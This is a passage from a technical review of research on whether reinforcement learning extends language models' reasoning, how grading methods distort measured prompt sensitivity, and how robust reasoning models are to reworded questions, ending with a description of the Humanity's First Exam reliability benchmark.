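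*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea but complicates it. The paper adapted Zhang and colleagues' method to compare training on hard problems alone with training on a mixture. A small model trained only on the hardest problems scored 43% on new problems of that difficulty, and 85% when easier problems were mixed in. In a similar comparison, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a released model with 3 billion parameters, scored 53% without the easier problems and 96% with them. A mixture that stopped at two thirds of the test difficulty still gave 92%, so training only on easier problems worked better than training only on the kind in the test. Training only on very easy problems did not work.

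Ran-Milo and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simple one-layer network. The network receives a starting point and the jumbled links of two separate chains, and must output the end of the chain that contains the starting point. On a long chain, an untrained network almost certainly makes a wrong step before the end. It then finishes at the right end half the time by chance, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good. The training time needed grows exponentially with chain length if the training data contains no short chains, but only polynomially if it contains enough of them, in which case the network learns to follow chains step by step. The proof assumes that the network starts with a slight preference for moving forward along a chain.

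Another experiment tested whether models that know individual steps can combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three pre-trained models, each with under 2 billion parameters, two operations on strings of five digits. One is DataAlchemy's position shift, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. The models learned each operation almost perfectly. But when problems combined the operations in sequences of two to four, none of the models solved any of the 150 problems in 64 attempts at each.

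Reinforcement learning left two of the three models at zero. The third, Google's Gemma 3, rose to an average of 48%. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before this training. A few worked combinations made a large difference to the other two models. After 100 of them, a Qwen3 model solved 6% of the test problems on one attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. After 300, it solved 75% before reinforcement learning and 99% afterward.

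Qu's zero scores, from models that had mastered the separate steps, are hard to reconcile with one of Liang and colleagues' results. Their model, fine-tuned only on single operations, solved 92% of three-step puzzles. It was more than twice as large as any of Qu's, and its working kept a full record of what remained to be done, but neither study isolates the reason for the difference in results.

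Another objection to Zhang and colleagues' finding is that 128 attempts may be too few to show that a solution was out of reach. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) allowed 1,024 in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for shortening strings of letters. For example, if "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" shortens to "a", then "bae" shortens to "a" in two steps. The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the 32 hardest test problems, the pre-trained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on easier problems, it solved such problems within 16 attempts by merging rules, for instance by shortening "bae" directly to "a".

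Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when they taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Reinforcement learning let the model solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Before this training, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly applied one merged rule that its training had never required.

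But the difficulty in both tasks comes from the token limit. The hard problems need no new rules, only more steps than the limit allows. With a higher limit, the pre-trained models might have solved some of them without shortcuts. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can create new shortcuts than that it can make unsolvable problems solvable.

### How much earlier exposure is enough

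Problems can fall outside the training distribution because of their setting as well as their length. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on problems set in a zoo, with 2 to 20 operations, and added varying amounts of problems set in a school, with only two operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length. When school problems had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the models still failed on longer school problems. At 1%, they succeeded even on those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

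For school problems with up to 10 operations, most correct solutions had the same structure as solutions to zoo problems. With more operations, and enough earlier exposure to schools, more of the correct solutions had structures that did not match any zoo problem, so the models were doing more than replacing animals with schools.

The 1% threshold depends on the rest of the training. In a separate experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pre-training data but covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. The model did well on school problems after reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone. In another experiment, simple school problems made up 1% of the pre-training data. This helped little when they made up 1% or less of the reinforcement learning problems, but raising that share to 10% increased pass@128 by 76 points.

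The arrangement of training examples can matter more than their number. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pre-training data contained several shortening steps in a row. Models that saw long runs of these steps later learned to merge rules. A model that saw about as many shortening steps, but more scattered, mostly did not.

Reinforcement learning also adds less once pre-training includes enough of the longer problems. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pre-training problems near the top of the 2-to-10-operation range, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. A larger share always led to better final results. The gain from reinforcement learning was largest at a share of 20%, where pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by more than 22 points, and it shrank as the share grew further.

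Developers can also fill gaps between the two stages with mid-training, in which the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a narrower set of worked examples that resemble the later practice problems. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning on the same range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, these models beat those trained with reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points, using the same total computation.

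The best split of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while 80% was better for 15 to 20. With larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, so mid-training made success more reliable but didn't always widen the range of problems the model could solve. Qu's few hundred worked combinations helped in a similar way on a smaller scale, by giving reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

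### From small models to large ones

The results of Zhao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues are compatible. In both, models failed when the training data lacked something essential, such as the meaning of an operation or any real exposure to a setting. DataAlchemy mostly tests narrowly trained models without training them on the new task, apart from the brief extra training that repaired some failures. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on varied problems, then on problems just beyond those. The strong claim in Zhao and colleagues' title, that chain-of-thought reasoning may be a mirage, fits their narrow models better than models with broader training.

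These results are hard to extend to models trained on much of the public Internet. A large model's training data probably includes most everyday operations and settings many times, in many wordings, so few questions would be as unfamiliar to the model as F2 was to one trained only on F1. Gaps are more likely in unusual combinations and specialised subjects. Experiments with two operations provide little evidence of how often such gaps occur.

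It is also unclear how the thresholds scale. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1% of the pre-training data was about 100 million tokens. For a large model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a new setting would need 100 billion tokens if the share of the data matters, but only 100 million, or 0.001% of the data, if the absolute amount matters. Very few subjects could supply 100 billion tokens, so large models would have gaps almost everywhere in the first case and comparatively few in the second. The experiment cannot show which case holds because it used a 100-million-parameter model trained on a fixed amount of text. Larger models may also learn more from each example.

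The models in these experiments write much shorter reasoning than released reasoning models do. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and most of the DataAlchemy models wrote only one intermediate string. Models trained from scratch on correct solutions also have no examples of noticing a mistake and starting again. DeepSeek-R1 and its successors can try several methods and check their results, which might help them recover from an unfamiliar step, but experiments on the small models could not test this.

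Experiments that start from pre-trained models are somewhat closer to practice. Ran-Milo, Liang, Abdulsalam and their colleagues, and Qu, all report results on such models, but none has more than 4 billion parameters, and the tasks are still artificial. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the ambiguity and variety of natural language. These studies also provide very little evidence about prompt sensitivity, since their programs phrase each problem in only a few fixed ways.

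The need for some successful attempts probably carries over to large models, because it comes from how the training assigns scores and does not depend on size. The specific numbers, such as 1% exposure or practice up to four operations past the pre-training range, probably don't carry over. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends the abilities of full-size models as it did for these small ones.

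Outsiders can look for a released model's edge of competence without seeing its training data, by giving it many attempts at each of a range of problems and picking out those it solves only occasionally. That would locate the model's limit but would not show whether missing training data caused it. Researchers can answer that question with models trained on known data.

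## How grading methods affect measured prompt sensitivity

Tests of released models can measure prompt sensitivity more directly than experiments on small models. But some grading methods reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. If rewording a prompt changes only the form of a model's answers, these methods will record a drop in accuracy. Several studies have tried to work out how much of the reported sensitivity arises this way.

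### Early measurements of format effects

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that varies the format of a prompt and searches for the formats on which a model does best and worst. For example, it can change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE -" or number the options with Roman numerals instead of letters, but it doesn't change the wording. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

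Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and later papers often quote this figure. Spreads remained large with bigger models or more worked examples in the prompt. A spread can only grow as researchers try more formats, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread in about 17% of tasks.

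Answers were graded in two ways. In probability ranking, the model writes nothing, and a program takes the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. In exact prefix matching, the model writes a reply, and a program checks whether it begins with the correct answer, ignoring capitals and spacing. Median spreads were higher under prefix matching than under probability ranking, at 12 to 28 points depending on the model. This may be partly because, in some formats, the models often gave none of the permitted answers.

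The grading method could reverse which format looked better. On a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under probability ranking but lowered it from 61% to 33% under prefix matching. This comparison assumes that both results come from the same model.

### Answer-matching rules and model judges

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that grading causes much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where a conventional grading rule existed, they compared it with a model acting as judge. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, saw the question and decided whether the tested model's reply matched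 the correct answer.

The largest contrast was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under probability ranking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28, or 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a point, and average accuracy was about 90%. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation across 12 templates and may be a misprint for 1.7.)

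The wording of the templates may explain this. One template specifies the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will begin with "I", so the probabilities of the bare option letters as the first token may be a poor guide to the option it would choose.

Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and calculated the average Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order never changes and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the correlation rose from 0.30 under probability ranking to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. It was 0.90 when the judge graded all seven models, probably because the commercial models scored well above the open ones, so much of the order would stay the same across templates.

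A rigid grading rule can penalise a correct answer, as in this example from NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories. The usual rule counts shared words, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Suppose the correct answer is "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years". Only "years" matches, so precision (the fraction of the reply's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the fraction of the correct answer's words that are in the reply) are both 1/2. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is then 0.5. The wrong answer "20 years" would also score 0.5, and an exact-match rule would give "Fifty years" zero. If one prompt template leads the model to write "50 years" and another "Fifty years", its F1 score on that question falls from 1 to 0.5, although its answer is the same.

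A well-designed rule can avoid the problem. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule simplified each expression and checked whether it equaled the correct answer. Grading with the rule and grading with the judge both gave a rank correlation of 0.96.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues changed both the grading method and the output being graded, because the judge graded written replies and probability ranking involves no reply. A simple program that extracted the chosen option from each reply might have given results as stable as the judge's.

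### A single character between examples

The same doubt applies to a result from Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. Prompts for multiple-choice tests often begin with a few solved examples. Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 options that included the line break, comma and question mark. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, accuracy varied by 18 to 29 points for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and by 16 points for a Llama model with 70 billion. They could put any of the three smaller models in first place by choosing the separator.

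GPT-4o varied even more, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign. But 27 of the 30 separators gave between 65% and 79%, so most of the gap comes from the other three: the question mark, colon and exclamation mark.

Su and colleagues graded the open models by probability, but they graded GPT-4o with a pattern that searches its replies for an answer letter. They had to rewrite the pattern because the original misread GPT-4o's replies. Some of GPT-4o's low scores may therefore reflect answers that the new pattern also missed, and grading the same replies with a judge would help determine whether this happened.

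The prompts may also have been unclear, since a question mark is an odd way to separate two exam questions. Telling the model which separator the prompt used raised a Qwen model's average on MMLU from 50% to 64% and narrowed its spread from about 24 points to 16. It also raised the averages of the two Llama models, but their spreads hardly changed.

### Stable averages and stable answers

Stable accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, as in this invented example of a model answering ten questions under two prompts:

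| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 70% |
| Prompt B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |

The model gets four of the ten questions right under one prompt and wrong under the other, even though the standard deviation of its accuracy is zero. Hua and colleagues' main results are standard deviations and rankings, which cannot show such changes.

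Their human graders provide better evidence. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%, so correctness varied with the template on almost half the questions. Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that templates have little effect, but a user who asks a hard question once might get a wrong answer because of the template.

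Agreement among all 12 templates is a strict standard, because one odd result breaks it. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement between pairs of templates with what chance would produce. It was 0.67 on GPQA Diamond, which means that pairs of templates disagreed 33% as often as they would by chance. Chance disagreement is at most half, so two templates picked at random disagreed on at most about 16% of questions. The overall kappa of 0.81 implies at most about 9%. Some of this disagreement may be run-to-run noise, since the models answered each prompt only once.

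Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed a score for this kind of instability. It is the share of prompt pairs that give different results on a question, averaged over all questions. The score for the table is 0.4, and Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if its score is below 0.1. In their tests of eight open models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was stable on commonsense questions but the most sensitive of the eight on competition mathematics, so a score from one subject may not hold in another.

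*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance across prompts for the same question. In the table, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each of the four questions whose result changes has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so the average within-question variance is 0.10. The prompt therefore accounts for 48% of the total. In the study, it accounted for about half of the variance for most open models, and over 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

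These shares can make prompt sensitivity sound worse than it is. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly under each of two prompts but misses a different one each time, only two results change, yet the prompt accounts for about half the variance. Romanou and colleagues also included typing errors and stray symbols among their prompt changes. They ran each prompt once, so their shares include random variation. With paraphrases alone, the average loss was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5.

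### The judge's own sensitivity

Replacing a rule with a judge could move the sensitivity from the model under test to the grader. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges by giving each judge every item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions. They subtracted each judge's self-agreement on identical prompts from its self-agreement across wordings. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same rating for a summary's coherence 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when the instructions were reworded.

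Rewording the prompt reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points when judges rated coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, and it fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high and low. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent prompts produced the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions for one judge and seven of ten for another.

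Grading was easier for Hua and colleagues' judge because it could compare each reply with a correct answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with the human graders' overall, though less so on NarrativeQA, where the humans also disagreed more with one another. The judging still added some noise, and the choice of judge affected the models' apparent sensitivity. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own ARC-Challenge answers, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points, four times the 0.5 points found with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, although both figures are small.

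### Noise in tests of reasoning models

None of the seven models Hua and colleagues tested is a dedicated reasoning model. Ranking the answer options by probability before a reasoning model has written out its working would not show what the model can do. Its score also depends on how the testing program generates and reads that working.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects in nine small reasoning models. One of its benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices of tokens, moved scores on small benchmarks by 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved them by up to 8 points, even after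 averaging over several seeds. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models generally did best when the prompt included instructions for mathematics and used the model's chat template, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Leaving out the template lowered accuracy, particularly for models trained to follow instructions. Their grader recognises equivalent expressions, so rigid matching probably doesn't explain the drop. But a prompt without the template no longer matches the format the model was trained on, which is a bigger change than an ordinary rewording.

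A low limit on output length also reduced accuracy, because it cut off some responses before the model reached an answer. This could produce false evidence of prompt sensitivity, since prompt wordings that lead to longer reasoning would hit the limit more often.

The audit also helps estimate how many runs a rewording test needs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points (4.8 × √2), so a 7-point gap between two wordings could easily arise by chance. With ten runs of each wording, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 2.1 points, and a gap of more than about 4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs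 for benchmarks this small.

### What a sound test holds fixed

To attribute a difference to wording, researchers need to keep the questions, model version, sampling settings, output limit, software and hardware the same. They also need to use one grader with one set of instructions and check a sample of its verdicts by hand. In comparisons between models, however, the same settings may suit one model better than another. For these comparisons, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model and using it for every task.

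Prompt variants must also keep the same meaning, and mistakes are easy to miss. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, so a consistent judge appeared inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version after review.

Subtracting the variation between repeats of the same prompt has a pitfall. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku through an agent harness, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although agreement across wordings had also fallen, from 79.2% to 56.0%. The judge looked less sensitive to wording only because it had become less consistent overall. They therefore draw no conclusions from cases where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. (Harnesses can affect benchmark scores too.)

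A full test of this kind takes a lot of compute for reasoning models. Testing 12 wordings on 200 questions, with ten runs of each combination, requires 24,000 answers, or 240 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per answer.

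## Tests with reworded and closely related questions

Hua and colleagues did not test dedicated reasoning models. Other researchers have, but only on clearly written questions with checkable answers, not on misspelled prompts or moral dilemmas. Changes to the instructions or phrasing barely affect the average accuracy of the largest models, but even the best models sometimes fail to answer every version of an easy question correctly.

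### Exam questions under different instructions

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) used three prompts to test eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the multiple-choice admission test for American law schools. The minimal prompt just asked for the answer. The structured prompt gave the model the role of an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and a method, such as identifying the premises and ruling out each wrong option. The letter-only prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,037 questions from ten older tests.

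| Model | Parameters | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | undisclosed | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama | 8 billion | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
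| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 7 billion | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

None of the six larger models varied by more than 0.8 points. A small test can miss a real difference, so Ku checked whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between prompts. The data ruled this out in all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but in none for the two smallest models, whose answers varied too much.

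Ku also used the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, which came out after every model's training cutoff. Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 right with the minimal prompt and 74 with the letter-only prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53% with the minimal prompt and 70% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 older questions, the same two prompts gave almost equal scores. With eight models tested, one difference this strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Anyone who had tested only the Llama model on the short exam might have reported a 17-point prompt effect.

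Ku also counted how many individual answers switched between right and wrong after shuffling the answer options. Out of 1,037 questions, the count was 5 for GPT-5, 25 for DeepSeek-R1 and 308 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of this switching is probably run-to-run noise. When Ku repeated each question five times, GPT-5 gave the same answer every time on 93% of questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 35%.

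Ku describes the large models' remaining errors as deterministic, meaning they recur in every run, but the GPT-5 results only partly support this. GPT-5 got about 28 of the 1,037 questions wrong on its first attempt, and taking the most common of its five answers corrected 18 of them, so most of its errors were occasional.

Ku could switch off thinking, the reasoning a model writes before its reply, only in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. With thinking off, GPT-5's accuracy on the older questions fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude's from 97.9% to 95.4%. On the April 2025 test, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.5% and Claude's from 98.7% to 90.9%. Claude's drop on the older questions came almost entirely from logical reasoning, and its reading comprehension hardly changed.

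Thinking may also explain why the letter-only prompt did so little harm. Even when its reply is a single letter, a reasoning model can write a chain of thought first, which an older model cannot do. But Ku reports only how thinking affected accuracy, not whether results varied more across the three prompts without it, so the experiment does not establish that thinking made the models robust.

The LSAT results have two other limits. Ku changed the instructions around each question but not the question itself, and a model that scores 98% has little room to show a difference between prompts.

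### Rephrased and reversed questions about facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used a language model to write questions about them, each in two phrasings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more natural. They then gave the questions to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to each. A judge model compared the answers with the correct one, which avoids the problems of rigid answer matching.

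Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two phrasings across 104 statistical tests. These tests compared the distribution of scores, so changes on individual facts could have cancelled out. Two phrasings are also a small sample of the ways people might ask about a fact.

Reversing a question had a much larger effect. For example, the reverse of "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original Wikipedia passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. Without thinking, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking reduced this gap from about 9 points to 2.

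Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall depends on how the fact was first presented in training. This fits McCoy and colleagues' view that models respond to exact sequences of words, although switching between the two phrasings that kept the same order made no measurable difference.

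The pattern was similar for rare facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of its stored facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Thinking cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

When models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had thinking on, a larger share of their answers to the same question was correct. Calderon and colleagues therefore concluded that thinking did not help these models mainly by making their answers more varied, which would also raise the chance that one of the eight was correct. This conclusion does not extend to Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, which lack such training and wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to.

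The study counts a model as knowing a fact if more than half of its answers are correct on each of the four questions about that fact. This standard still allows many mistakes, since five correct answers out of eight per question are enough, which corresponds to a pass^4 of only about 7%.

### The order of two names

Word order can matter even when it doesn't change the meaning. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They asked about each pair in both orders, using six templates, and asked separately for the numbers, such as each river's length.

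The models' direct answers often contradicted the numbers they had given. Comparing those numbers would have produced more correct answers. To find out what influenced the direct answers, Lehmann and colleagues selected a balanced set of questions in which, for example, the larger item was equally often first or second and equally often famous or obscure. In every model, the order of the names had more influence than fame or word associations. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often as when it was in the other position.

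In most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than whether the model had the numbers right. The larger models relied more on their numbers. Chain-of-thought prompting made models of every size rely more on their numbers and narrowed the accuracy gap between large and small models. A model that first writes down both lengths can compare them, so the order of the names is less likely to decide its answer. This may partly explain why shuffling the options made so little difference to the large reasoning models in Ku's study.

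### Logic problems told as stories

Large models make more mistakes on harder problems, which leaves more room for differences to appear. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses 2-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of either-or statements, and the model has to decide whether all of them can be true together and, if so, give true-or-false values that make them true.

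In this small example, everyone is on either the Blue team or the Red team:

- Either Ann is Red or Ben is Blue.
- Either Ben is Red or Ann is Red.
- Either Ann is Blue or Cat is Blue.
- Either Cat is Red or Ann is Blue.

If Ann is Blue, the first statement makes Ben Blue, and the second then makes Ann Red. If Ann is Red, the third makes Cat Blue, and the fourth then makes Ann Blue. Both choices lead to a contradiction, so the puzzle has no solution. Every unsolvable 2-SAT puzzle contains a loop of this kind, so a program can change the wording and the logic separately. It can rename Ann, shuffle the statements or move the puzzle from teams to door locks without changing the answer. It can also make one half of the loop longer and the other shorter while keeping the same number of statements.

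Es-sebbani and colleagues generated ten unsolvable puzzles of each length and wrote each one in six settings, giving 60 questions per length. Qwen3-Next, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters, got all 60 right when the puzzles had five statements, so none of the settings caused it to fail at that length. Its score fell to 97% with 20 statements and 77% with 100. GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, fell from 92% on the shortest puzzles to 40% on the longest, and one of the smaller Phi reasoning models fell from 83% to zero.

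These drops come from longer chains of logic, not from rewording. Es-sebbani and colleagues also report that accuracy changed sharply when they altered a puzzle's structure but kept its length and other surface features fixed. A researcher who accidentally changes a puzzle's structure while rewriting it could therefore mistake the effect for sensitivity to wording.

The yes-or-no part of the test can also overstate a model's ability. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model without reasoning training called all of the shortest unsolvable puzzles solvable. The same tendency gave it a score of 100% on a set of solvable puzzles with ten statements, but only 1.7% of its arrangements worked. The reasoning models got 80% to 93% of their arrangements right. At 15 statements, however, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model still called every puzzle solvable but found a working arrangement for only 55%. A test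 of rewording that recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have missed many of these failures.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Turning on thinking helped in the LSAT and recall studies, but more thinking does not always help. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which the reasoning models of mid-2025 became less accurate as they reasoned longer. Some were very easy counting questions with irrelevant details added, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more these details distracted them.

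OpenAI's o-series models were less affected by the distractors, but when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply the method for the puzzle instead of answering the question asked. A mismatch with the training distribution would produce this kind of error, because the famous version appears in the training data far more often than the trivial one.

The two sets of results are compatible. Ku compared thinking with no thinking, whereas Gema and colleagues compared shorter with longer thinking and chose tasks on which longer thinking made performance worse. Their results therefore show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. The models tested are more than a year old, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

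### What one wrong answer can prove

Simple questions that defeat advanced models spread quickly on social media. In February 2026, one such question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, but a model that considers only the distance will recommend walking.

A single wrong answer shows that a model can fail, but is little evidence of how often it does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. If 1,000 people each ask it once, about 100 will get a wrong answer, and they have more reason to post their result than the other 900. Someone who sees only the posts might conclude that the model always fails. Getting the right answer after rewording the question is also weak evidence that the original wording caused the failure, since asking again in the same words would probably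 have worked too.

One correct answer is just as weak as evidence of reliability, because a model that is right only half the time has a 50% chance of producing one.

### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures whether models can repeatedly answer simple questions correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose which basic skills to test by starting from social-media posts about new models' elementary mistakes, then adding public lists of failures and elementary exams. They wrote new questions so that models could not have seen them in training.

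Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts covering 20 skills, such as counting objects, following formatting rules and simple arithmetic. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of a neon sign and has to list the color of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without web search or code.

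The main measure is family pass^4, which extends τ-bench's pass^k from one prompt to four. A model succeeds on a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, from four attempts at each of the four prompts. The more lenient family pass@4 measures whether a model can solve the family at least once.

One mistake can lower the score sharply under this rule. Suppose a model answers three of the prompts correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five. Only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four runs on the fourth prompt are entirely correct, so the family's score would be one third if estimated with τ-bench's method, although 23 of the 24 answers were correct.

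The five best models averaged 96% to 98% on a single attempt and 100% on family pass@4. Their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with a mean of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the best, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4. Faisal reports a family pass^4 of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

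GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops only from 97.8% to 92.4% because its mistakes are concentrated in a small number of families. If they were spread at random across all answers, it would get 16 out of 16 on only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It gave roughly 72 wrong answers out of 3,264 and fell short of a perfect score on the equivalent of about 10 of the 136 families. For a user, the model is almost perfectly reliable on most of these simple tasks and noticeably unreliable on a few.

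The scores are also somewhat uncertain because there are only 136 families. The standard error is about 2 points for a score of 92% and about 3 for a score of 80%, so small differences between models may be due to the choice of families. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families. This is appropriate because a model that fails one prompt in a family is more likely to fail the others.

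#### How the choice of questions affects the scores

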